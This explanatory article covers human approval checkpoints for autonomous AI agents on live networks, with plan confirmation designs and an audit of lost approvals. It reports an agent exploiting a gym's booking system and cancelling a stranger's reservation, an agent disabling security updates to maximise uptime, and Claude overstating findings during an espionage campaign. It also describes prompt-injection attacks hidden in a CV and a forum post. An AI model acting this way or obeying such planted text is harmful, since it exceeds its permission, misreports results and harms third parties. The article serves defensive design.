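# Human approval checkpoints for autonomous agents on live networks, and when to require them

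## What an approval checkpoint is and where it can be placed

An approval checkpoint is a point at which an AI agent must stop and wait until a person approves. An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by using tools over many steps, without a person directing each one. Some agents work on live networks, meaning connected machines in real use, where they can scan computers, change settings, publish pages or delete files that people depend on. Because a checkpoint takes someone's time, slows the work and may not stop the mistake it is meant to prevent, the practical problem is deciding where to put one and when to do without.

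### Agents and live networks

There is no agreed definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which is about handing over a task. Anthropic's focuses on who picks the steps, and describes large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) directing their own process and use of tools. Someone who is happy to hand over a task may still want a say in the steps.

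A model on its own only produces output such as text. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from NIST, the US standards institute, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. The model writes a request, such as a command to run on a server. The scaffolding runs the command and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next request. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) divides this cycle into perceiving, retrieving, planning, acting and observing. One job can repeat the cycle hundreds of times.

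A checkpoint is most reliable in the scaffolding, between the request and its execution, where the software holds the command until a person answers. Writing "ask before you delete anything" into the model's instructions is weaker because it works only if the model follows the instruction. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), likewise prefers approvals that the system enforces, where possible, to ones that exist only in the prompt.

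Developers often test agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and tight limits on what the agent can reach. If the agent wrecks the sandbox, they can throw it away and start a new one, but they can't reset a live network this way. NIST limits its inquiry to agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", and approval is worth discussing only because of such changes.

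A live network is different partly because other people own or use the machines. An agent that sends too many requests to an outside service can slow it down for everybody else, and the owner of that service never agreed to take part. A person who spots a problem in the log also needs several seconds to stop the agent, which can run many commands in that time. Some actions are also harder to undo than others. IMDA contrasts an agent that books meetings, which it can rebook, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Many actions are only partly reversible. For example, a technician can restore yesterday's database from a backup, but this loses the orders that customers placed this morning.

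### The example: repairing a company's web servers

Suppose a company runs twelve public web servers, which host its shop, a support forum, a careers page and some older sites that nobody has looked at for a while. An employee asks an agent to find and repair the outdated software on these servers. The employee is the operator, the person who sets the agent to work.

The objective is the result the operator asks for, which here is servers without outdated software. The scope is the machines and accounts the agent may use and the kinds of action it may take. In this job, the scope covers the twelve servers, the maintenance account, and updates and restarts, but not changes to customer data. A plan is the sequence of steps the agent intends to take to reach the objective, and an action is one command or change. The steps in this job differ greatly in what they can break.

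| Step | What it does to the server | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Read the version number in a server's reply | Adds one ordinary request | Nothing |
| Scan for open services and known flaws | Sends many requests; can slow or crash a fragile machine | Nothing, unless something crashed |
| Log in and list the installed software | Uses an account; may expose passwords in settings files | Nobody can unread a password, only replace it |
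| Test whether a flaw really works | Runs an attack on the company's own machine | Depends on what the attack altered |
| Install an update | Replaces program files | Easy with a copy of the old version, harder if the update also converted a database |
| Edit the settings | Changes how the site behaves | Easy with a copy of the old settings |
| Restart the server | Cuts visitors off; the site may not come back up | Nobody can give back the lost minutes |
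| Delete old files | Removes data | Impossible without a backup |

An agent's objective, scope, plan and actions may not match. Many plans can fit one objective, and some of them are bad. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by security agencies from five countries, describes an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates because they cause reboots. The agent meets its objective as worded but defeats the purpose. An action may also serve the objective but fall outside the scope, as when the agent finds an outdated neighbouring server and repairs that too.

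Scope also differs from autonomy. IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space" (which systems it can reach, and whether it can only read them or also write to them) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to act). An agent that can only read version numbers can do very little damage, even if it makes all its own decisions. Narrowing an agent's scope is often an alternative to requiring approval.

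Authorisation is permission from whoever owns or controls a system, and it is separate from the operator's approval. For example, a company's careers page may run on a recruitment firm's server. If the operator approves a scan of that page, the recruitment firm still hasn't authorised it.

### Where the person can stand

The earliest place for a checkpoint is before the run. In an objective confirmation, the agent restates the objective, usually with a plan, and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. This takes little of the person's time because it happens only once, and it is a good time to clear up misunderstandings. An operator who meant only the shop and the forum will probably notice the mistake on reading "twelve servers, including four archived sites". But the agent has not yet looked at most of the machines, so nobody can confirm what it has yet to find.

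How much control a confirmation gives a person depends on what they can do with the plan. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes versions of one research agent that differ in this respect. In one, the user edits the plan directly. In another, the user asks for changes and the agent revises the plan. In a third, the agent displays its plan and continues without seeking feedback. This third version informs the user but has no checkpoint, because the agent doesn't wait for a response.

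In an action approval, a person accepts or rejects one proposed command or change during the run. If the agent proposes to delete a folder, the operator sees the server name and folder path, and can refuse the deletion without stopping the rest of the job. However, a single job can require many approvals. If the agent runs thirty commands on each of twelve servers, someone has to review 360 requests, which takes two hours at twenty seconds each. Most designs therefore require approval for only some actions. Zhou and colleagues describe escalation triggers, which let the agent run freely until a proposed action touches sensitive data, cannot be reversed, or is one in which the agent has low confidence.

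Someone has to decide which actions need approval. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent could reliably tell that an action is consequential enough to ask about. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the decision to the system's designers or operators, not the agent. On the web servers, that might mean a fixed rule that restarts and deletions always wait for a person and version checks never do. A fixed rule will require some unnecessary approvals, such as for deleting an empty temporary folder, but the operator can know in advance what it covers.

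Under live supervision, a person watches the run and can stop it, but the agent does not wait for permission. This suits slow processes and damage that builds up gradually. If an agent is updating twelve servers and the first comes back with a blank page, the supervisor can halt the job before the agent updates the rest. Live supervision can't prevent a deletion that takes half a second, because it finishes before anyone has read the command.

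A person can also review the work afterwards, from logs or from the state of the machines. Zhou and colleagues include in this category designs in which a person inspects the agent's finished work before it becomes final. These designs are late checkpoints. For example, the agent repairs a copy of the shop, and the public sees the repaired version only after someone has checked it. Once a change is live, a reviewer can find damage and help repair it but cannot prevent it.

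In unattended operation, nobody approves or watches the agent's actions as they happen. A company may choose this because the work is harmless, happens overnight, or would be dangerous to delay. For example, a server with a known flaw stays open to attackers until someone approves the update. A person can still confirm the agent's objective beforehand and review its actions the next day.

An automated reviewer can take the person's place during the run. This is a separate model or classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that allows or blocks each proposed action. It doesn't get bored, and it can answer far faster than a person. Whether it recognises a bad command is another matter, and the same doubt applies to people. The usual measure is the catch rate, the share of harmful proposals that a reviewer rejects:

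catch rate = harmful proposals rejected ÷ all harmful proposals

If an agent proposes twenty harmful commands and the reviewer rejects fifteen, the catch rate is 75%. Judging the reviewer also requires the share of harmless proposals they wrongly block, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100% but prevents the agent from repairing any servers.

A human reviewer's catch rate may change over the course of a day. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests accumulate. IMDA pairs it with automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output because a machine produced it. It suggests watching for reviewers who almost never reject a request or who answer very fast. Both signs are ambiguous. A reviewer who approves 358 of 360 requests may have stopped reading them, or the agent may rarely make a bad request.

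### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe these arrangements as having a human "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the idea in a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems by whether they had a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) uses all three categories for robotic weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without human input. For the web servers, action approval puts the operator in the loop, live supervision puts the operator on it, and unattended operation leaves the operator out.

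DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the vocabulary of humans "in", "on" or "out of" the loop is no longer useful, partly because a person's position depends on how the loop is defined. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to what is ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on it, merely monitoring, if the loop is only keeping speed and distance. The same is true of an operator who confirms an agent's objective and then goes into a meeting. That operator is in the loop if the loop is the whole job, but out of it if the loop is each command. Both descriptions are accurate, so a company could truthfully advertise a "human in the loop" even if the operator clicked only once.

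The phrases also don't indicate how good the involvement is. Human Rights Watch classes some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision is so limited, and a technician with forty log windows open may be providing equally limited supervision. It is usually clearer to say what the person saw and whether the agent had to wait.

There are also finer scales, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely. Feng and colleagues use five roles for the user of an agent: operator (here in the narrower sense of someone who directs all the work), collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision separate from ability, so even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every step. Their observer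 can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but the agent is supervised live only while someone is reading the logs and otherwise runs unattended.

### When the instruction comes from somewhere else

All of this assumes the agent is doing what the operator asked. Prompt injection breaks that assumption through text in a page, file or tool result that the agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate. On the company's support forum, a stranger could post a message telling maintenance agents to copy the server's password file to an outside address. The agent would read that message when it opened the forum to check the forum's version number.

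*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. Language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data; both reach the model as text. The paper suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", which an outsider can trick into using its powers on the outsider's behalf. An objective confirmation offers little protection here, because the operator gives it before the agent has read the forum. At an action approval, the reviewer could notice the strange copy command if they are still reading the requests.

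A related failure can happen without hidden text. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a hypothetical example in which a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch everywhere and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it and nothing checks whether this employee may give such an order. Deleting the logs also destroys records that a later review would have needed.

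### Three questions for any case

What did the person confirm? What did the agent then do? Which checkpoint would have changed the outcome?

Suppose the operator approved a plan whose last line was "remove old files", and the agent then deleted a folder called "archive-2019" from which the shop was still serving customers' invoices. The operator had confirmed an objective and a vague step, and had never heard of the folder. An action approval showing the full path might have saved the invoices, but only if the request went to someone who knew what the folder was for. The operator might well have approved the deletion because of the folder's name. Live supervision would have been too slow, and a review the next morning would have helped only if there was a backup.

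## Confirming the objective in chat before the agent starts

Confirming the objective requires little software, only a place to store the plan while the agent waits and a way to interpret the operator's reply. *Plan Confirmation*, from the agent-building toolkit ABI-Core, provides code for a simple version. The feature is still in alpha, so its details may change.

### From the request to the reply

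When the operator sends a request in chat, the software uses a language model to pick a planning method and then break the request into an ordered list of actions. It saves this list and the original request in the session context, a record that lasts from one message to the next. It then shows the operator an objective, the planning method and the numbered actions, and ends its turn without starting any of the actions.

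In ABI-Core's code, the objective shown on the screen is a copy of the operator's request, so checking the objective can't reveal whether the model understood the request. A misunderstanding shows up only in the list of actions. For example, if an operator writes "fix the old servers", meaning the two oldest machines, the objective will also read "fix the old servers". The first sign of trouble will be an action such as "list the software on all twelve servers".

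A short function matches the operator's next message against words such as "yes", "sí" and "no", or against fixed codes that an interface's buttons can send. An approval starts the run, and a rejection discards the plan. If the operator wants changes, the agent asks what they are, adds the answer to the original request, writes a new plan and asks again. Any other message counts as a new request, so the agent writes another plan instead of acting. ABI-Core doesn't explain how the function treats a mixed reply such as "yes, but leave the forum alone", so an operator with that answer would do better to press the button for changes.

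After approval, the software clears the saved plan from the session context and works through the actions in order. Each action is only a sentence, such as "install the missing updates", so a further step has to choose the commands that carry it out. The published code does not compare those commands with the plan.

If a request arrives outside a session, the software has nowhere to save a plan, so the agent skips the checkpoint and runs immediately after planning. ABI-Core tells developers that the feature needs a session, but a script could still call the agent without one. On a live network, it would be safer for the agent to refuse such requests.

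### Plan mode in coding agents

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a more elaborate version, called plan mode, in its coding agent Claude Code. The model, Claude, reads files and runs exploratory commands before it writes the plan, and the software normally blocks edits until the operator approves. Claude can therefore base its plan on what is on the machine, whereas ABI-Core's example agent plans from the request alone. On a live network, however, the exploration may itself be a scan that somebody should have authorised.

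The operator can edit Claude's plan directly, send it back with comments or approve it. One approval option keeps a manual check on every edit, and another usually switches the session to "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the operator. Approving the plan therefore also sets how closely a person will check the rest of the work. After that, the permission mode determines which actions need approval, and Anthropic describes no separate check of each action against the approved plan.

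Limits that the operator types into the chat are not guaranteed to hold either. If the operator writes "don't push" (send code changes to the shared copy), the auto-mode classifier will block matching actions. But the software doesn't store this as a rule. The classifier rereads the conversation each time, so the limit may be lost when a long conversation is shortened to fit the model's memory. For a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, a setting that blocks the action in every mode.

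An agent can sometimes make changes before the operator approves its plan. If the operator has started Claude Code with the option to bypass permissions, the software stops enforcing plan mode's blocks and relies on an instruction telling Claude not to edit. xAI's *Plan Mode*, which covers another coding agent, warns that its version blocks the editing tools but not the shell, the command line, which can also write files. The block also doesn't extend to subagents, the helper agents that the main one starts. Almost all the work on the company's web servers would go through the shell, so this kind of plan mode would protect them only if the operator had also set the agent to ask before running shell commands.

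### Two confirmations for the web servers

What the operator gets from any of these designs depends heavily on the text they approve. Here is a vague confirmation for the job of repairing the company's web servers:

> **Objective:** Find and fix outdated software on the company's web servers.
> **Plan:** Scan the servers for known flaws, update anything out of date, then clean up and check that the sites work.
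> Reply "yes" to start.

A more careful one takes longer to read. The addresses come from a range reserved for examples.

> **Objective:** Install current security updates for the web software on eight servers, 203.0.113.11 to 203.0.113.18.
> **Not included:** The four archived sites (203.0.113.19 to 203.0.113.22) and any address not listed above.
> **Allowed:** Check versions, log in with the maintenance account, back up a server, install updates from the official source, restart each server once.
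> **Forbidden:** Attacking a server to test a flaw, deleting files, changing customer data, using any password found during the work.
> **Time:** Sunday, 02:00 to 05:00, one server at a time.
> **I'll stop and report if:** A backup fails, a site doesn't load within five minutes of a restart, an update would convert a database, or the job seems to need something not listed as allowed.
> **Assumed, not checked:** 203.0.113.14 is a spare and has no visitors.
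> I'll start when you reply "yes."

An agent that follows the text faithfully could still do very different things under the two versions.

| Possible action | Under the vague confirmation | Under the detailed one |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the careers page on a recruitment firm's server | Arguably covered by "the company's web servers" | Outside the listed addresses |
| Attack the shop to see whether a flaw works | Arguably covered by "check for known flaws" | Forbidden |
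| Restart the shop at noon on Monday | Covered by "update" | Outside the time window |
| Delete the folder "archive-2019" | Covered by "clean up" | Forbidden |
| Carry on after the first site comes back blank | Nothing tells the agent to stop | The agent must stop and report |
| Restart 203.0.113.14 without warning anyone | Covered | Also covered, because everyone thinks it is a spare |

The detailed version takes longer to read and can also delay updates. If an update needs a package from an unlisted source at three in the morning, the agent will stop and the server will stay vulnerable until someone wakes up. That delay is probably acceptable for a routine update, but less so for one that fixes a flaw attackers are already using.

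Developers who let agents run for long periods already write down stop conditions. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, examined fifty publicly shared "loops", reusable instructions that tell a coding agent what to pursue, how to check the result and when to stop. In 74% of them, the writer named the ways the run could end, such as success, blocked or out of budget. Only one of the fifty relied mainly on a human checkpoint to verify the result, whereas 70% used automatic tests or fixed rules. These are coding jobs, where a failed test does little harm, but on a live server a failed test may mean that customers can't reach the shop.

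### What the pause catches

A confirmation is a good way to catch a misread request, provided the operator reads the plan as well as the objective. If someone asks the agent to "bring the forum up to date" and the plan wrongly includes posting this month's announcements, the operator can correct it before anything goes public.

Wrong targets are also easy to catch when the confirmation includes addresses. An operator may notice that 203.0.113.81 should have been 203.0.113.18, whereas "the forum server" would look correct in either case. This works only if the operator knows the addresses or looks them up, so printing the name beside the address helps.

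An agent has to guess at whatever the operator left out, and the line for assumptions gives the operator a chance to reject those guesses. For example, "I assume that visitors can tolerate a short interruption" might remind someone of Sunday's sale.

A pause for confirmation also prevents some accidental runs. An operator might send a half-written request or paste a message meant for a colleague into the agent's window. With a checkpoint, the agent shows an unwanted plan but doesn't act on it. Checkpoints are harder to use for runs that start on a schedule or in response to an event, because there may be nobody around to reply. Either the agent waits, perhaps over a weekend, or someone approves the job in advance and the checkpoint no longer guards against starting at the wrong moment.

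### Methods nobody mentioned

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man's AI assistant had exploited a gym's website to book classes for him. The details come from the man's own description of events. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked for a place in a sold-out class, and the agent exploited a weakness in the booking system to reserve places months further ahead than customers were normally allowed to book. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports several weeks instead of months. He then asked the agent to move him up a waiting list. The agent found that the system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list.

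The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) responded that the user had not explicitly approved this method and that the agent could not reverse it. ASD classes the behaviour as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the objective as worded by taking a shortcut that conflicts with what the person intended.

Confirming the objective probably would not have helped, because the man wanted the agent to "move me up the waiting list" and would have said yes. Approving a plan might not have helped either, because the agent discovered the missing safeguard only while working. A request to approve the action "cancel another customer's reservation" would have given him a real chance to object. ASD recommends that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly where they may affect other users or outside services.

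Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* asks whether the man should have told his agent to book a class without hacking anything or kicking anyone off a waiting list. It calls that instruction "awfully specific". A list of forbidden methods works only if its writer can foresee the bad ones, and Engadget is right that ordinary users won't think of such things.

A list of allowed methods avoids some of this difficulty. "Use only the buttons the website offers me, and change only my own bookings" rules out both exploits without anyone having to imagine them. The user still has to think of writing it, so it may belong in the agent's standard settings. The list would also make the agent fail more often, as it should have here if the class was full and the waiting list wasn't moving.

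PBS reports a wider explanation from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley: agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their original instructions don't explicitly outline. If people used this as the test for when to intervene, they would intervene far too often. They delegate work so that they don't have to outline every action, and most of the actions they leave out are harmless.

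### Scope that exists only in words

A similar problem arises when the confirmation doesn't limit which systems the agent may access. While updating the shop, the agent might find a settings file with the password for the customer database. Logging in could reveal more outdated software, so it would fit the vague objective. The operator didn't mention the database server because they weren't thinking about it.

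Adding a list of addresses improves the text, but the agent can still misread or forget it. The operator can enforce some of the limits by configuring the systems around the agent. A firewall can block every address except the eight servers, and the maintenance account can lack permission to delete files or log in after 05:00. Other lines are difficult to turn into settings; for example, a firewall can't detect whether a site "looks broken".

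*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes enforcement much further, proposing an operating system in which an agent must submit a manifest before it starts. The manifest is a structured declaration of the files, network domains, tools and outputs that the task needs, and the system creates only the connections it lists. If the manifest doesn't mention network access, the agent has no function it can call to reach the network. The manifest can also mark effects that need a person's confirmation, such as sending email or deploying a service.

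Their proposal is a design, and they don't report a trial of it. It also depends on someone writing a good manifest, because one that permits "all company servers" would only enforce the vague confirmation. But it would restrict the agent's access, whereas in ABI-Core's version the operator approves a description of the work and the agent keeps whatever access it already had.

### Facts that are wrong or go out of date

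A confirmation compares the agent's understanding with the operator's, so it can't detect an error they share. In the detailed example, both believe that 203.0.113.14 is a spare server. Perhaps they relied on the same inventory, which a technician didn't update after moving the shop's payment page to that server last month. The operator reads the agent's assumption, agrees and approves a restart that stops customers from paying.

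The remedy is to check the network itself. The agent could count recent visitors to 203.0.113.14 before presenting its plan, just as Claude Code explores before proposing edits. If the agent doesn't check, labelling the line "assumed, not checked" at least shows the operator where a mistake could be.

The facts can also change after the operator approves the plan. The spare may be idle at 02:00 and take over from a failed shop server at 02:40. When ABI-Core receives an approval, its code doesn't check whether the situation has changed, so an operator who replies the next morning approves a plan based on the previous day's facts. A stop condition can require the agent to check each server again just before restarting it, and to ask for a new confirmation if the result has changed. This adds a few requests per server, which seems worthwhile on a network where machines swap roles.

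Prompt injection, such as the malicious post on the support forum, is another change that an earlier approval can't cover. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a user who authorises only a summary of some experimental results. The agent's process may also be able to open other files, use the network and start programs, and an attacker who hijacks it can combine these abilities. Limiting access reduces the damage but may not eliminate it, because an agent that legitimately reads internal data and writes reports could still leak the data in a report.

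### A plan that looks right

Everything so far assumes that the operator can recognise a bad plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. Each participant did six everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, in a simulation with no real consequences. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was sound (setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip) and three for which it was flawed (exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair).

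The researchers divided participants into four groups based on two conditions. Participants could either edit the plan before the run or had to accept it as written, and they could either correct the agent's actions step by step or only received the result. Everyone was asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted an answer as "calibrated" if the person trusted a top-quality plan or distrusted a worse one.

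On the sound plans, 75% to 97% of participants in each group answered correctly. On the flawed plans, only 3% to 27% did. Being able to edit made no significant difference to accuracy on any flawed plan. Among participants who could not edit, for whom a correct answer meant distrusting the plan, 3% to 21% answered correctly.

These numbers should be read with care because a flawed plan could still lead to the right result. The credit card plan was imperfect, yet the agent completed the task correctly in 72% to 78% of runs by the groups that couldn't edit it, so trusting the plan was often reasonable. The currency task is much clearer evidence of misplaced trust. Its plan put two transactions in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so every run with the original plan missed a transaction and failed. Even so, 80% to 89% of the people who saw that plan trusted it.

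He and colleagues suspect that the plans' appearance was partly responsible. The plans were neatly structured and covered most of what the task required. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The format error in the currency plan was fairly technical, though a tutorial had explained it. An administrator might spot an error in a server plan more easily than these participants did, or might also accept a plan because it is a tidy numbered list.

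Editing raised the share of correct results in the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But participants also edited plans that had nothing wrong with them, and the average quality of all three sound plans fell. In the alarm task, the share of correct results fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. People who could edit also found the work more mentally demanding and felt less confident about the plan. An operator who feels obliged to change something at every confirmation could therefore make a good plan worse.

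Even when the plan had the top rating, the agent got the task wrong in 235 of 717 cases, about a third, usually by filling in a wrong detail or failing to produce a valid action. In the trip task, the plan was sound but the agent tended to choose an unsuitable itinerary. Letting people check the individual steps raised the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%, which is still poor. But these errors didn't exist yet when participants approved the plan, so reading it more carefully couldn't have caught them.

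Current models make far fewer such blunders than GPT-3.5-turbo, so the failure rates shouldn't apply to a modern agent. It is less clear whether people have become better at judging plans. Better models will produce fewer bad plans, but an operator who has approved fifty good ones in a row may not read the next very closely. The participants also had little at stake, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. It would be useful to repeat the study with administrators and their own servers.

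### An operator who wants the harm

A confirmation checks whether the agent's objective matches the operator's, so if the operator wants to break into someone else's network, a clear and accurate confirmation will help them do it.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code to attack roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort.

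The operators kept approval checkpoints for the decisions that mattered to them: the move from surveying a target to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimates that there were perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example sequence in the full report, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, the agent worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

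These are Anthropic's estimates, based partly on the volume and timing of requests, and the company can see only how people use its own models. It also corrected an early figure for the speed of the attack, from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second. The corrected figure is still consistent with people making a few decisions over the course of a large amount of automated work.

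Claude frequently overstated its findings, sometimes claiming that credentials worked when they didn't or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to validate these results before approving the next stage. A legitimate operator who relies on an agent's summary of what it found on twelve servers has the same problem, and ten minutes may not be enough to check four hours of work.

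This campaign had humans in the loop, in the usual sense of the term, at every major decision. But the organisations under attack had not authorised it, and no reply from the operators could change that. The operators had also falsely told Claude that the work was legitimate security testing, so if asked to restate their purpose, they would only have repeated the lie. An outside check did work when the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection. The company banned the accounts as it identified them over the following ten days.

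## An audit of whether approvals and rejections take effect

The examples so far assumed that an agent does the work if an operator approves it and doesn't if the operator rejects it. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, an audit published in November. The assumption mostly held, but some approved work never happened and a few rejected actions went ahead.

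The audit separately measures "refusal safety" and "authorization completeness". Refusal safety means that no rejected action happens after the decision, even one that is later reversed. Authorization completeness means that every approved action happens within a set number of turns, provided it is still possible and any conditions on the approval still hold. A program can easily score perfectly on only one of these. In the baseline runs, a program that did nothing respected all 100 rejections but completed none of the 100 approved actions, while a program that did everything carried out all 100 approved actions and all 100 rejected ones.

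Deng and colleagues scored each run by checking the business records afterwards, such as whether an order was still active, instead of having a language model judge the transcript. They tested whether the model requested the approved action, whether the scaffolding ran it, and whether fixed workflows treated approval and rejection differently.

### Models that leave approved work unfinished

The model tests used a simulated shop where an agent cancels orders, changes addresses and exchanges items. Each of three models faced 100 situations twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection.

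| Model | Approved cases completed | Cases where a rejected action happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The models left seven of 300 approvals unfinished and never carried out a rejected action. With a hundred cases per model, finding no failures is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.7%.

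In one of the seven cases, GPT-6.1-Sol confused the address on a customer's profile with the address on an order. In another, it cancelled one order and then asked again about a second one that already had approval. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost track of an approved exchange as the conversation went on. At least one of the seven may have been the right behaviour, because GPT-6.1-Sol found that an exchange would change the price and asked for a fresh confirmation.

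Deng and colleagues suggest that models follow rejections more easily than approvals because they can decline immediately, but after an approval they have to remember what they still have to do. In 3,300 further runs, all with approvals, the models left 68 unfinished, or about 2%. If a job involved twelve approved server restarts and that rate applied independently to each, about one job in five would leave at least one server not restarted. The real rate could well be lower, since the researchers chose situations that looked risky.

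They also tried restating exactly what the person had approved. On 30 matched tasks, this raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150, but the gain came from only three tasks and could be due to chance. With the restatement, Claude Haiku 5.5 did better on two tasks and worse on three.

### Approvals that the scaffolding loses

An approval can also be lost after the model requests it. To isolate this, Deng and colleagues kept the model's requests the same and varied how the scaffolding handled the replies.

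Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, could fail to carry out an approved action when several confirmations were pending at once. When an agent proposed cancelling two orders, ADK cancelled both if the approvals arrived one after the other or in separate messages, but only one if they arrived in a single combined reply. This happened in all three tasks with all three models, even though ADK had received both approvals. In the web-server job, an operator might tick "restart the shop" and "restart the forum", press a single button, and get only one restart.

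The toolkit already has a way to match replies to requests. According to Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools*, each reply should carry the ID of the request it answers. Google labels the feature experimental. In the toolkit described in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the developer's program resolves each pending approval individually, and any unresolved request pauses the run again. When Deng and colleagues replayed the cancellations through OpenAI's toolkit and another called LangGraph, neither lost an approval in the comparable runs.

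Another problem arose when the software saved a run and restored it later, which is common because a person may not answer until the next morning. Suppose the agent starts a backup and asks for permission to restart the server at the same time, and a later step needs both to finish. The backup finishes, and the software saves the run while it waits for the operator. When the operator approves in the morning, the software still has the backup and records the approval, but it has lost the note that a step was waiting for that approval. As a result, it never puts the restart back on its list of work.

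CrewAI's *Human Feedback in Flows* describes a feature that pauses a run, collects a person's feedback and can use it to choose the next step. In CrewAI version 1.15.37, Deng and colleagues found that 336 of 672 approved actions never happened because of this kind of lost bookkeeping. All 672 rejections held. After they repaired the bookkeeping in a copy of the code, all 672 approvals went through. The researchers ran the same 42 proposals repeatedly through a chosen set of pauses and restarts, so the result doesn't mean that CrewAI loses half of all approvals.

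Like an ignored rejection, a lost approval can be dangerous on a live network. An operator who sees "approved" beside a security update will probably believe the server is protected, even if the update was never installed.

Approvals can also last too long. In simulated banking tests of Agno 3.1.12, another toolkit, a person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up part of the reserve, and Agno made the transfer anyway in all four such runs with each model. In other runs, the person sent a follow-up message withdrawing one transfer and approving a different one. The stored approval for the withdrawn transfer was still active, and Agno made that transfer before it processed the message, again in four runs per model.

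### Workflows that continue after a rejection

In the workflow tests, no model decides how to act on an approval or rejection. n8n is a platform for automating work by connecting steps in a diagram. Deng and colleagues selected 100 public n8n workflows with approval steps and could compare an approval with a rejection in 59 of them. A rejection stopped the protected action in 55, but in the other four (6.8%) the action happened anyway.

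Three of the four workflows waited for an answer but never checked what it was. After a rejection, one sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post. The fourth workflow followed its rejection path, but a step on that path set the status to "Approved". Changing that word to "Pending" fixed the error. The researchers intercepted the outgoing requests, so nobody received any of these messages.

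All four workflows would pass an inspection that only checked for an approval step before the action. Rejecting a harmless request and observing what happens is much more informative. The test should also include leaving a request unanswered. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes an n8n template with separate paths for "approved", "rejected" and "timed out", where the "timed out" path passes the request to a manager.

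### Tying a decision to one action

These failures can all be fixed by recording exactly what the person decided and keeping the record open until there is proof that the work is done. Deng and colleagues propose that the record preserve the latest decision, its conditions and any unfinished work through every pause, restart and handover.

An ordinary log isn't enough for this audit. A line saying "Alice approved" doesn't identify what she approved or under which rules, as Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits*. In their design, the software saves the decision together with the evidence the reviewer saw, and a separate program checks this record immediately before the action. Only that program holds the password or key needed to act, so the agent can't skip the check.

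Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, adds that an approval should still be in force when the action occurs, and that the facts it depends on should still be true. Exact matching also matters because researchers have shown that an approval can be applied to a different action from the one displayed.

Here is what a record could look like for restarting one of the company's web servers, 203.0.113.14, which the operator believes is a spare.

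| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approved by the operator on Sunday at 02:10 |
| Action | Restart 203.0.113.14, once |
| Evidence shown to the operator | Backup finished at 02:04; no visitors in the past hour |
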